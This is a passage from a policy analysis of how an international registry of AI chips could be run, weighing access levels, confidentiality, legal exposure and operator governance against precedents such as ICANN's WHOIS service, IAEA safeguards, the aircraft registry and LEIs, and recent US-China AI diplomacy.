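| An official invents a sale abroad | The operator can ask the buyer to confirm | The log can reject it until the other country accepts | The two countries may never compare records |
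| The central computer stops | All updates stop | Transfers between countries stop | There is no central computer to stop |
| A country leaves | The others keep its old records | The others keep only the log's list | The others keep only what it sent them |

National databases with a central log look like the best compromise for a registry with rival members. Careless security in Malaysia would expose Malaysian records but not American or Chinese ones, and the log would still prevent two countries from claiming the same chip. This would cost more than a central database because every member would need its own security staff. Investigators would also have to wait for foreign records, as they do with medicines. If only close allies took part, a single database would probably be cheaper and safer.

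The log's operator could also refuse to connect a country until its database had passed a security test, much as the Commission did when it let registries reopen. This was a powerful sanction in the carbon market because a company could not deliver an allowance without a working registry, but chips can be delivered without one. If the operator stopped accepting Malaysia's transfers, the cloud company could go on reselling chips and the records would fall further behind. The operator would probably do better to keep accepting Malaysia's entries, mark them as doubtful and send inspectors there first.

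## Who may see the records?

The damage from a break-in depends on how much of the register is secret. If the operator published every entry, a break-in would expose no secrets, but thieves, commercial rivals and foreign armies could all read the same information without one.

OHGOOD, the plan for a non-profit register, lists four levels of access. At the narrowest, each government sees only the chips in its own country. This is a minimum, because a government could pass a law requiring companies to hand over those records anyway. At the second level, every member government sees every chip, through a body it nominates, such as a national AI safety institute. At the third, the operator could also admit vetted outsiders, who would explain why they needed the data and wait for a committee to decide, as researchers do for confidential US census records. At the widest level, anyone can read the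 register.

The table applies these levels to the 10,000 chips in Malaysia. The assumptions are that each level adds readers to those allowed at the previous level, and that the rival state is a member whose companies compete with the foreign developer.

| Access | Owner (the cloud company) | Host state (Malaysia) | Rival state | Researcher | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips only | Its own entries | All entries in Malaysia, including the developer's name | Nothing about Malaysia | Nothing | Nothing |
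| All member states | Its own entries | All members' entries | All entries in Malaysia, including the developer's name | Nothing | Nothing |
| Vetted outsiders | Its own entries | All members' entries | All entries in Malaysia, including the developer's name | Whatever the committee approves | Nothing |
| Public | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

At every level, the entries would still show 9,750 chips at the cloud company until somebody counted them. More readers would improve the chance that somebody noticed the other 300. A technician might know that some racks were empty, or a buyer might look up a second-hand chip and find that the seller didn't own it.

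### The case for publishing everything, and the case against

OHGOOD would make the register public by default. It argues that openness makes dangerous uses of chips harder to hide, lets anyone study who has computing power, and earns public trust. The operator would also save the cost of guarding the data. OHGOOD points out that lists of internet addresses are public even though they reveal some military ones, and that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors.

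Neither precedent is very close, because internet addresses can't be physically moved and reactors are too big to hide. OHGOOD's basic register would record owners but not precise locations. The plan treats locations as a possible later addition, which governments might not want to publish. Its argument for openness is therefore weaker for a register that records where each chip is.

Businesses would be the first to object. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information as a separate risk from loss of personal privacy. In the Malaysian case, the foreign developer's competitors would learn that it had rented 9,450 chips and could guess that it was planning to train a large model. Chip designers would see one another's customers in far more detail than the European Commission allowed tractor makers to.

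Personal privacy is a smaller problem, because most owners of AI chips are companies and OHGOOD would keep only an order number for someone who bought a chip for gaming. But the register would name the people who ultimately own each company. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that let anyone look up such owners, although it accepted that journalists and campaigners against money laundering could have a legitimate interest in the information. A public chip register in Europe would probably have to leave out these owners' names.

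The security objection is the strongest. The 200 resold chips would be worth about $8 million at $40,000 each and would fit in 25 servers. OHGOOD's plan concedes that even if the register left out locations, thieves might combine it with public data on ships, planes and trains to work out when chips were moving. If the register included locations, an enemy could use it to choose targets. North Korea had the same fear about listing its nuclear sites. Secrecy would protect small or military data centres more than the largest ones, which outsiders can find from their size and power supply.

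If the United States and China could see each other's registry entries, each might stop assuming the worst, but a government that found itself far behind might rush to catch up. Both can already consult rough public estimates, so publishing national totals would probably alarm them less than suddenly releasing every entry.

### Releasing part of the record

An operator could set different levels of access for different information in the register. It could publish totals by country and chip type, which would satisfy much of the public interest in who has computing power. Malaysia could prove its total cryptographically without listing its sites. But totals can still reveal secrets. If Malaysia's total rose by 10,000 chips in a month when only one data centre opened, anyone could infer that data centre's size. Statistical offices deal with this by withholding a figure when too few companies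 contribute to it, and a registry operator could do the same or publish less often.

Someone buying a used chip needs to know whether the seller is its registered owner, which a total can't show. The operator can answer yes or no without naming anybody, so the small firm could check all 200 chips before paying. To stop a competitor from rebuilding the register by trying millions of serial numbers, the operator could limit queries or require a code that only the chip's holder would know.

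Investigators need more than a yes-or-no answer, so they could file a request that states its purpose. Domain-name companies already use such requests. Cloudflare's instructions, *WHOIS requests*, ask people who want hidden data to identify themselves and anyone they represent, list the data they want, give their legal grounds, and promise to use the answer lawfully. An American official who found one of the missing chips in China could ask for that chip's history without seeing the cloud company's other 9,999 entries. If the operator logged each request, the supervisory authority could later look for officials who had asked without a good reason.

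The log would need as much protection as the register. If the cloud company learned that someone had asked about those 300 chips, it would have time to prepare a cover story.

Delaying disclosure is the simplest protection, but it works only for facts that become less sensitive over time. A thief can't use last month's delivery route, and a developer's choice of chips reveals little after two or three years. But a data centre's address helps an attacker for as long as the building is in use.

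### Domain names after 2018

A largely public register can later close, as happened with domain names. Anyone could once look up the name, address, email and phone number of most domain owners in a directory called WHOIS. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, most registrars (the companies that sell domain names) stopped showing these details. They still hold the data, as VPNLab's *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026) explains, and anyone with a legitimate reason can ask for it.

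Since November 2023, ICANN has offered a central form for these requests. It forwards each request to the registrar, which decides whether to disclose the data. ICANN (2026) reported that people submitted just over 3,700 requests in the first two years. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%. Trademark and other intellectual property owners made 32% of the requests, and law enforcement made 16%.

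Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt* reports that 29% of 3,337 completed requests were approved and 61% were denied. These figures are consistent with ICANN's if ICANN's percentages also count the roughly 360 requests that were still open.

Even the higher approval rate looks low, partly because many of the denials were not really decisions about privacy. ICANN's *Registration Data Request Service Usage Metrics* (2024) reports that registrars denied 597 requests in the first few months. Registrars said the law prevented disclosure in 218 of those cases, and another 141 requests were incomplete. Tucows, a large registrar that left the service in 2025, said that a fifth of the requests it had recently received were misdirected, often by people who needed help with their own domains, and that the system counted these as denials. If the same were true of every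 registrar, excluding misdirected requests would raise the approval rate from 29% to about 36%.

Tucows discloses data more often when requests come to it directly. Its OpenSRS business reports that 80% of the 118 requests it received in the first quarter of 2026 led to disclosure, which it attributes to teaching people how to ask. That was its best quarter, and its long-run rate is nearer 61%. These rates exclude people who give up before making a request. In the ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Standing Committee Report* (2025), companies that use domain data complained that more than 60% of eligible searches never became requests, largely because the forms were complicated.

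Speed has varied too. Murphy (2025), a journalist who covers the domain industry, reports that approvals took 3.3 days on average in March 2025 and denials just over a week, down from 42 days for denials the previous October. Three days would be too slow for a customs officer trying to stop the chips at a port, but fast enough for an inspector worried about a banned training run, since the 300 missing chips would need about 39 days to reach the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

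In October 2026 ICANN was testing, with the FBI and Interpol, a faster way for police to request nonpublic domain registration data. Officers would sign in directly, but only in cases involving an imminent threat to life, a risk of serious injury, a threat to critical infrastructure, or child exploitation. The registrar would have 24 hours to answer, or up to 72 in complex cases, and could refuse if it thought the case wasn't urgent, according to ServerNews' *ICANN тестирует решение для доступа правоохранительных органов к закрытым данным WHOIS*. Each police force would have to name the officers who could use the system. A chip registry could copy most of this and treat a shipment about to cross a border as urgent.

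The service's worst weakness is that registrars can leave. At its peak in February 2025 it covered 60% of domains in participating registries, but by the end of that November it covered only 46%. Governments that advise ICANN want participation made compulsory, and ICANN's board has asked its policymaking GNSO Council to consider this.

The service has also been expensive for what it does. Murphy estimated that in its first year it cost ICANN between about $300 per request and $3,200 per successful request. Domain Brief reports that, by ICANN's estimate, a system that judged requests centrally instead of forwarding them could have cost as much as $107 million a year.

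Linked national chip registries would have the same problem if each country decided for itself which foreign requests to answer. Malaysia could refuse an American request to see who had rented the cloud company's chips, just as a registrar can refuse a trademark lawyer. Members would need common grounds for disclosure, a deadline for replies, and someone to hear appeals. Central review should cost much less for chips than for domains, because a few large companies own most of the chips and far fewer people would have a reason to ask about them.

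### What the IAEA keeps confidential

The IAEA's public reactor database covers buildings that outsiders could mostly find for themselves, but the agency keeps what its inspectors learn confidential. *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the model for inspection agreements under the nuclear treaty, bars the agency from passing that information to any state, organisation or person. Its board and staff who need specific details for their work may receive them, but only as far as the job requires. The agency can publish a summary of a country's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the country agrees.

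Older IAEA rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, forbid each employee to reveal a commercial or industrial secret except to the director general or to colleagues the director general has authorised. Applied to chips, these rules would allow less access than OHGOOD's second level does. A rival state would learn whether Malaysia's figures added up but would not normally see the entries.

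The agency also tries to limit what it holds. It may ask for only the minimum information about a site, and if a state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. American companies can ask their nuclear regulator, the NRC, to keep a document from being physically sent to the IAEA. The NRC weighs the harm to the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate, and considers the IAEA's duty of secrecy. A chip operator could likewise give the registry only a customer's code number and let inspectors read the name at the data centre.

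Military chips need a separate rule. The model nuclear agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not ban, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must tell the agency about the withdrawal, promise not to make weapons with the material, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency does not learn any military secrets, and inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use.

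If Malaysia's armed forces bought 500 chips, the same rule would let the operator record the number and type without naming the base. But an official could also use the rule to hide the cloud company's 300 missing chips by saying that the army had them. Requiring notice before each transfer would help prevent this. Under a treaty meant to limit AI development, though, the exemption might cover the chips that a rival most wanted to know about. The operator would then have to let inspectors visit military sites under special rules or accept unverified figures for those sites.

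The IAEA has not always kept its information secret. In 2012 it acknowledged that hackers had taken experts' contact details from one of its old servers. In May 2025 it reported a more serious breach, telling its members it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, director general Rafael Grossi said this had happened a few years earlier and that the documents included information from member states and the agency's own assessments. Iran called the accusation slanderous and said the agency had offered no proof.

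The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask on future visits. The agency's report did not explain how Iran got them. In a chip registry, an equivalent leak would tell the cloud company which 100 entries an inspector planned to check. The company could then make sure those chips were in their racks, and the 96% chance of finding a gap would disappear. The registry's operator should therefore choose its samples as late as possible and tell very few people.

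The IAEA's report on Iran was confidential, but Reuters saw it. Any document that goes to dozens of governments is likely to reach a journalist, so the registry's operator has good reason to send only findings to its members and keep the underlying entries to itself.

### Who could force the operator to open the register

Confidentiality rules bind an operator's staff, but a court or government might still order the operator to disclose its records. A company or non-profit has to obey the law wherever it is based, and often wherever it does business. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. A Swiss non-profit that kept its register on an American company's servers could be exposed to such a demand, unless it encrypted the records and kept the only key.

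Some government demands for records do not need a judge's approval. PC Gamer's *US Department of Homeland Security has reportedly demanded personal information*, relaying a New York Times investigation, describes hundreds of administrative subpoenas that the department sent to internet companies to identify people who criticised or tracked its immigration officers. Companies can refuse, and the department must then ask a court to enforce the subpoenas, but Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some. Foreign customers might reasonably expect American chip companies running a register to do the same.

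China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An industry consortium with offices in China and the United States could receive an American order to produce records that Chinese law barred it from handing over.

Private parties can also obtain records through the courts. In 2026 a court in The Hague ordered two registrars to identify the people behind websites that sold fake Formula 1 tickets, according to Legal 500's *Formula 1 Disqualifies Fraudsters* (2026), an article by the winning lawyers. In London, a woman whose name someone had attached to thousands of domains leading to pornography won a disclosure order against three domain companies, which had seven days to comply. Solicitors Journal's *MKR v Cloudflare*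 (2026) reports that her claim against Cloudflare's British company will take longer, because the two sides disagree about whether that company or its American parent holds the data. A cloud company that accused a rival of dealing in stolen chips might bring a similar claim against a chip registry.

An intergovernmental operator would have much stronger protection. Under a 1959 agreement on the IAEA's privileges, its archives are "inviolable" wherever they are, so a court or police force in a country that has accepted the agreement can't search them or order the agency to produce them. The model inspection agreement requires other states to grant whatever immunities the agency needs to do its job. But in a 1988 case about the International Tin Council, Britain's highest court held that a document lost its immunity once an authorised official had given it to an outsider. A chip agency that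 hired a company to run its database would want host countries to confirm that the immunity covered the contractor's servers.

The immunity would cover the agency's copy of a record but not the company's. If Washington wanted to know who had bought an American designer's chips, it could demand the sales records from the designer. Malaysia could do the same with the cloud company. Immunity would matter most when a government could not get the records at home, such as when an American court wanted the agency's list of Chinese data centres. It would not protect the records from Chinese or American spies.

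## Who controls the operator, and would the United States and China accept it?

Immunity would protect the operator's records from the courts, but not from whoever appoints the operator. A government that could dismiss the registry's director or cut its funding might obtain a customer's name or delay an awkward finding without a court order. Three existing registries, all of which include the United States and China, reduce this risk by having one organisation keep the records and another supervise.

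### A company that registers claims on aircraft

A bank that lends an airline money for a plane risks someone else claiming the plane after it flies to another country. Governments addressed this risk in 2001 by adopting the Cape Town Convention, which created an online registry of loans, leases and sales. information.aero's *International registry of mobile aircraft assets* explains that a registered claim takes priority over an unregistered one. The registry identifies each airframe or engine by its manufacturer, model and serial number, much as a chip registry would.

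The supervisory authority is ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, which writes the regulations and sets the fees. The operator is Aviareto, an Irish company that the airline technology firm SITA owns jointly with the Irish government. Aviareto has run the registry since 2006, after a worldwide tender, according to a company release on 50 Sky Shades. UNIDROIT's *Appendix 1 RFP for Aircraft Protocol* (2021) reproduces the original tender, which did not require the operator to be a state body. (UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts commercial treaties.)

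Each appointment lasts five years, after which ICAO can renew it or choose another company. According to ICAO's *International interests in mobile equipment (aircraft equipment)*, its council approved a fourth term for Aviareto from March 2021. The document also lists the fifteen countries, including the United States, China and Russia, that had nominated experts to the commission that advises ICAO on the registry. American and Chinese nominees have therefore already helped supervise a registry that a private company runs in a third country.

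ICAO can also dismiss the operator. Article 17 of the convention, which South Africa reprinted in its *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment Act, 2007*, requires ICAO, as the supervisory authority, to ensure that a new operator would have all the rights it needed to keep the registry running. The *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2001) also gives ICAO ownership of the database, so a company in a dispute with ICAO could not take the records with it. A chip registry should copy this rule, although ICAO has never had to use it.

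Aviareto must pay compensation if its error or a fault in the system causes somebody a loss. If it deleted a bank's entry and the bank then lost a plane to another lender, the bank could sue in the High Court of Ireland, which hears all cases against Aviareto. CTCAP's *Consolidated text* (2020), which combines the convention with its aircraft rules, also requires Aviareto to carry insurance that covers, for each event, at least the highest value of a single aircraft or engine, as ICAO determines it.

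The operator is not liable for false information that someone else supplied, and it has no duty to check that both parties to a deal consented to an entry. On those terms, the operator of a chip registry would be liable if it mistakenly deleted the entries for the 200 resold chips, but not if the Malaysian cloud company lied about the 300 missing ones.

An operator that was liable for its mistakes might wait too long before raising an alarm. Suppose it wrongly reported that the 9,450 rented chips had been diverted, and the cloud company had to switch them off for a week. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the company would lose about $3.2 million, which it could try to claim from the operator. The supervisory authority would therefore probably have to cover the cost of honest mistakes itself.

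Fees pay for the aircraft registry and for ICAO's supervision of it. A chip registry could raise money the same way. A $5 fee on each new chip would bring in about $16 million a year from Google's TPUs alone, at the rate Broadcom shipped them in the third quarter of 2026.

Finding a supervisor can be harder than finding an operator. Governments adopted a similar treaty for mining, farming and building machines in 2019. More than three years later, UNIDROIT's *Summary Report on the work of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2023) shows that it was still undecided whether UNIDROIT should supervise the treaty's registry or governments should create a new body. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the same supervisory role for a planned registry of claims on satellites, but the treaty behind that registry dates from 2012 and has not taken effect.

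### Regulators, a foundation and competing issuers

When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which of its many companies owed money to whom. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company in any country. In 2011, the G20's leaders called for the LEI to be governed in the public interest, according to the charter of the Regulatory Oversight Committee (2020).

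The Regulatory Oversight Committee oversees GLEIF, a non-profit foundation in Switzerland, under a 2015 memorandum that divides the work between them. The committee says its members are more than 65 financial regulators and other public authorities from more than 50 countries. They include the People's Bank of China and several American agencies. The regulators decide policy, while the foundation sets technical standards and accredits the organisations that issue the codes, according to the trade publisher JWG.

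The issuers compete for customers, and a company can move its code from one issuer to another. At first, each issuer needed a national sponsor. Global Custodian reported that the committee's first three issuers came from the United States, Germany and France, each backed by a regulator or finance ministry.

GLEIF can withdraw an issuer's accreditation, and the issuer's customers then move their codes to another issuer. GLEIF itself would be harder to dismiss. It doesn't have a contract that runs out every five years, and GLEIF notes that the regulators who observe its board meetings have no vote there. Their strongest power over GLEIF is probably writing the rules that make its codes useful. Since 2018, for example, EU rules have stopped investment firms from making most trades for a company without a code. If regulators no longer accepted GLEIF's codes, few companies would keep paying for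 them.

A chip registry could identify owners by their legal entity identifiers (LEIs) instead of inventing its own system. It could also let several accredited registrars keep the records and compete on price, but a smuggler would choose the least careful one. That registrar might accept a false sale of 300 chips, a more serious error than an LEI issuer recording the wrong parent company. The supervisor would have to audit every registrar often enough to ensure that none won customers by asking fewer questions.

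### How the United States let go of ICANN

For 18 years, the US government supervised the internet's central list of domain endings, such as .com and .cn. ICANN, a non-profit in California, managed the list under a contract with the Commerce Department, which could award the contract to somebody else. In 2012 the department rejected the first round of bids, so ICANN had to apply again.

In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its oversight role to a "global multistakeholder community", according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. In practice this meant companies, engineers, internet users and governments together. The United States said in advance that it would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental body in charge. Edward Snowden's revelations the year before about the extent of American surveillance had made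 many governments less willing to trust American oversight. NTIA, the department's internet agency, attributed the handover to an older policy, supported by three administrations, of moving the system into private hands.

Some members of Congress called this a giveaway that authoritarian governments would exploit, and four American states sued to stop it. *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) reports that a federal court in Texas refused to block it and that the contract expired on 1 October 2016. NTIA reported that Verisign, the company that maintains the master list, agreed a new contract directly with ICANN. Verisign therefore kept doing the technical work under a new supervisor.

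Today no government can dismiss ICANN. Groups that represent businesses, network operators, users and governments can together remove its board. ICANN is still a Californian organisation and has to obey American courts and sanctions, but it stayed neutral in March 2022, when it refused Ukraine's request to withdraw Russia's domain endings.

An American-run chip registry could follow ICANN's path and pass to an independent supervisor once it was working. China would have good reason to doubt that this would happen soon. American officials described their power over ICANN as largely symbolic, so they gave up little by ending the government's contract with it. A list of who owned the world's AI chips would be much more useful to them.

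| Registry | Who can dismiss the operator | What members gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft finance | ICAO | Priority over unregistered claims, and cheaper loans |
| Legal entity identifiers | GLEIF can remove issuers; regulators have indirect power over GLEIF | Companies can trade; regulators can see who owes what |
| Domain names | ICANN's member groups, acting together | An internet address that works everywhere |

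### Why a chip owner might prefer not to register

People who stay out of any of these registries harm themselves. An unregistered lender can lose its claim on a plane, and a website without a registered name is hard to find. The Malaysian cloud company's chips, by contrast, would run just as well unregistered. Registering them could expose the company's customers and make the company responsible for missing chips. Its government might also be giving a rival the evidence for limiting Malaysia's AI industry.

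The aircraft treaty opens with a promise of "broad and mutual economic benefits for all interested parties". A chip treaty would need some other incentive, such as access to new chips or the return of a deposit.

It could also have some of the aircraft registry's appeal, because cloud companies already use AI chips as security for loans. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. A lender would value a record proving that nobody else had a claim on the same chips. Suppose the Malaysian company borrowed $300 million against its 10,000 chips, and registration reduced the interest rate by half a percentage point. The company would save $1.5 million a year, compared with a one-off gain of $2.4 million from diverting 300 chips at the mark-up assumed earlier. The lender would also have a reason to count the chips, because they secure its loan.

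This would work best with mid-sized cloud companies, which are the hardest to monitor. Companies like Google would have little reason to register because they can pay for many of their chips out of profits, and an army would have no reason to. Companies that had registered to get cheaper loans might also leave once governments began using their entries to enforce export controls.

Even a registry that benefits its members can't protect them from a hostile government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions forced leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines, which then kept more than 400 foreign-owned planes. Russia was a party to the Cape Town Convention and the leasing companies could prove their claims, but that did not get the planes back. A chip registry would have the same problem if Malaysia's government kept chips that the registry listed as somebody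 else's.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Some governments want an international supervisor for AI. On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which carried the names of 22 leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability.

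An institution that enabled verification might well keep a chip registry, but the leaders did not mention chips, and the word "explore" does not commit anyone to action. Neither the United States nor China had signed when the text appeared, and the Netherlands was the only one of Belfield's five supplier states that had. The Dutch could report sales of chip-making machines, which would help to reveal a secret factory. The new institution would still need Taiwan, South Korea or the American designers to provide records of the chips themselves.

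Separately, the United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue was meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China described it in almost the same words but used "AI" where Washington wrote "super intelligence".

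The incident channel could be useful practice for a registry. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a law or system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. They would have to do much the same to exchange chip records. But a government can decide whether to report each incident, whereas a registry would require it to keep disclosing its computing strength even when nothing had gone wrong.

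President Trump gave little sign of wanting that. After the September summit, he said the United States led China in AI by at least a year and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

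Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

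None of these statements is an agreement to register chips, or even to discuss registering them. The dispute over chips was getting worse at the time. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access, which China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

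The United States and China are far apart in their public views of international oversight. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said "we have to be careful". His administration has preferred a voluntary accord with American companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December six of them, including Nvidia, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models but will not check where chips have gone.

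Xi has called for shared rules and technical standards, most recently at a conference in Shanghai in July. In Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of that meeting described no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Supporting common rules is easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. China may also have less to lose from rules that slow the leading country, so its greater enthusiasm is weak evidence that it would open its own records.

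### Which operator could each country live with?

Each of the four designs could fail in a different way. A government or company might capture the operator, meaning that it controls the operator's decisions for its own benefit. A member might veto a finding or leave the registry. Even if the registry worked well, the United States or China might refuse to believe it was neutral.

| Design | Most likely to capture it | Who could block a finding | If the United States left |
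|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental body | A bloc of member states | Depends on the voting rules | It would lose American inspections and most factory data |
| Supplier states | The United States | The United States, in practice | Taiwan, Japan and others could continue with less data |
| Industry consortium or non-profit | Nvidia, or whoever funds it | The vendors that supply the data | It would keep going only if the vendors still reported |
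| Distributed registry | Each government captures its own part | Nobody, but a country can dispute another's figures | The others would keep their own records |

China's best argument for an intergovernmental body is that China would be an equal member. It would help write the rules and could see American declarations that the Commerce Department would never show it. The best American argument is that only a treaty could get inspectors into Chinese data centres, including those full of Huawei's chips. Membership would also require the United States to reveal the size of its lead and China to reveal sites it may have worked hard to hide.

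Withdrawal would be especially damaging for this design. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest funder until it left in January 2026, and the agency had to cut jobs. Charging fees wouldn't protect a chip registry from the same problem, because if the US government told American designers to stop reporting, most of the fees would disappear along with the data.

Washington's best argument for a registry run by the supplier states is that it already has many of the powers it needs and would not need Beijing's consent. China can object that the office keeping the records would also decide which Chinese companies to punish. Belfield's offer of renewed access to advanced chips also looks less attractive to China than it did in 2024. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy under licence, because China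 was trying to build its own supply.

An industry consortium or non-profit fits American policy best, since the White House accord already relies on companies and outside auditors. China might also accept a non-profit more easily than an American agency, since its central bank accepted one for legal entity identifiers. But most of the reports would come from American companies, and Beijing would assume that Washington could read them. If the non-profit were in Switzerland and its supervisors included Chinese officials, Beijing could make sure that nobody changed the records after they arrived, but not that Nvidia had reported every sale to the US government's own data centres.

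A distributed registry would require the least from both countries. Trump would not have to "open it up", and China could keep Huawei's sales records at home. But neither country would have much reason to believe the other's total. Supporters can reply that an unverified total is still useful if each country backs it with a cryptographic commitment, because inspectors could check the old figures if relations later improved.

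Separating supervision from operation would help most with the first and third designs, in which a single organisation holds everyone's records. For example, the United States and China might each be able to veto the choice of operator, but not stop it from reporting that a country's figures didn't match. If 300 chips were missing from Texas, the operator could then report the gap to both governments even if Washington objected.

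The two countries could still punish the operator when its five-year term ended. China could refuse to renew an operator that had found a gap in Chinese records, and the United States could do the same after Texas. A single non-renewable term would remove much of that threat. The members would also need a rule for what happened if they couldn't agree on a successor. If the rule closed the registry, either country could shut it down by rejecting every candidate. If the rule kept the old operator on, the operator would have a reason to please whichever country was willing to block its replacement.

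A reserve operator might be the best solution. The members could choose two organisations at the start, perhaps one preferred by the United States and one by China, and have the second keep an encrypted daily copy of the registry. The second would take over automatically if the members missed the deadline. ICAO has never needed a reserve operator, because it can replace Aviareto without any one country's consent.

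Neither government has shown that it would accept even an exchange of national chip totals. McGuire, the former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, VOA reported. The exchange would go further than anything the two governments agreed at the summit or in Shenzhen, but it would not require an inspector, a shared database or an operator that both sides trusted.
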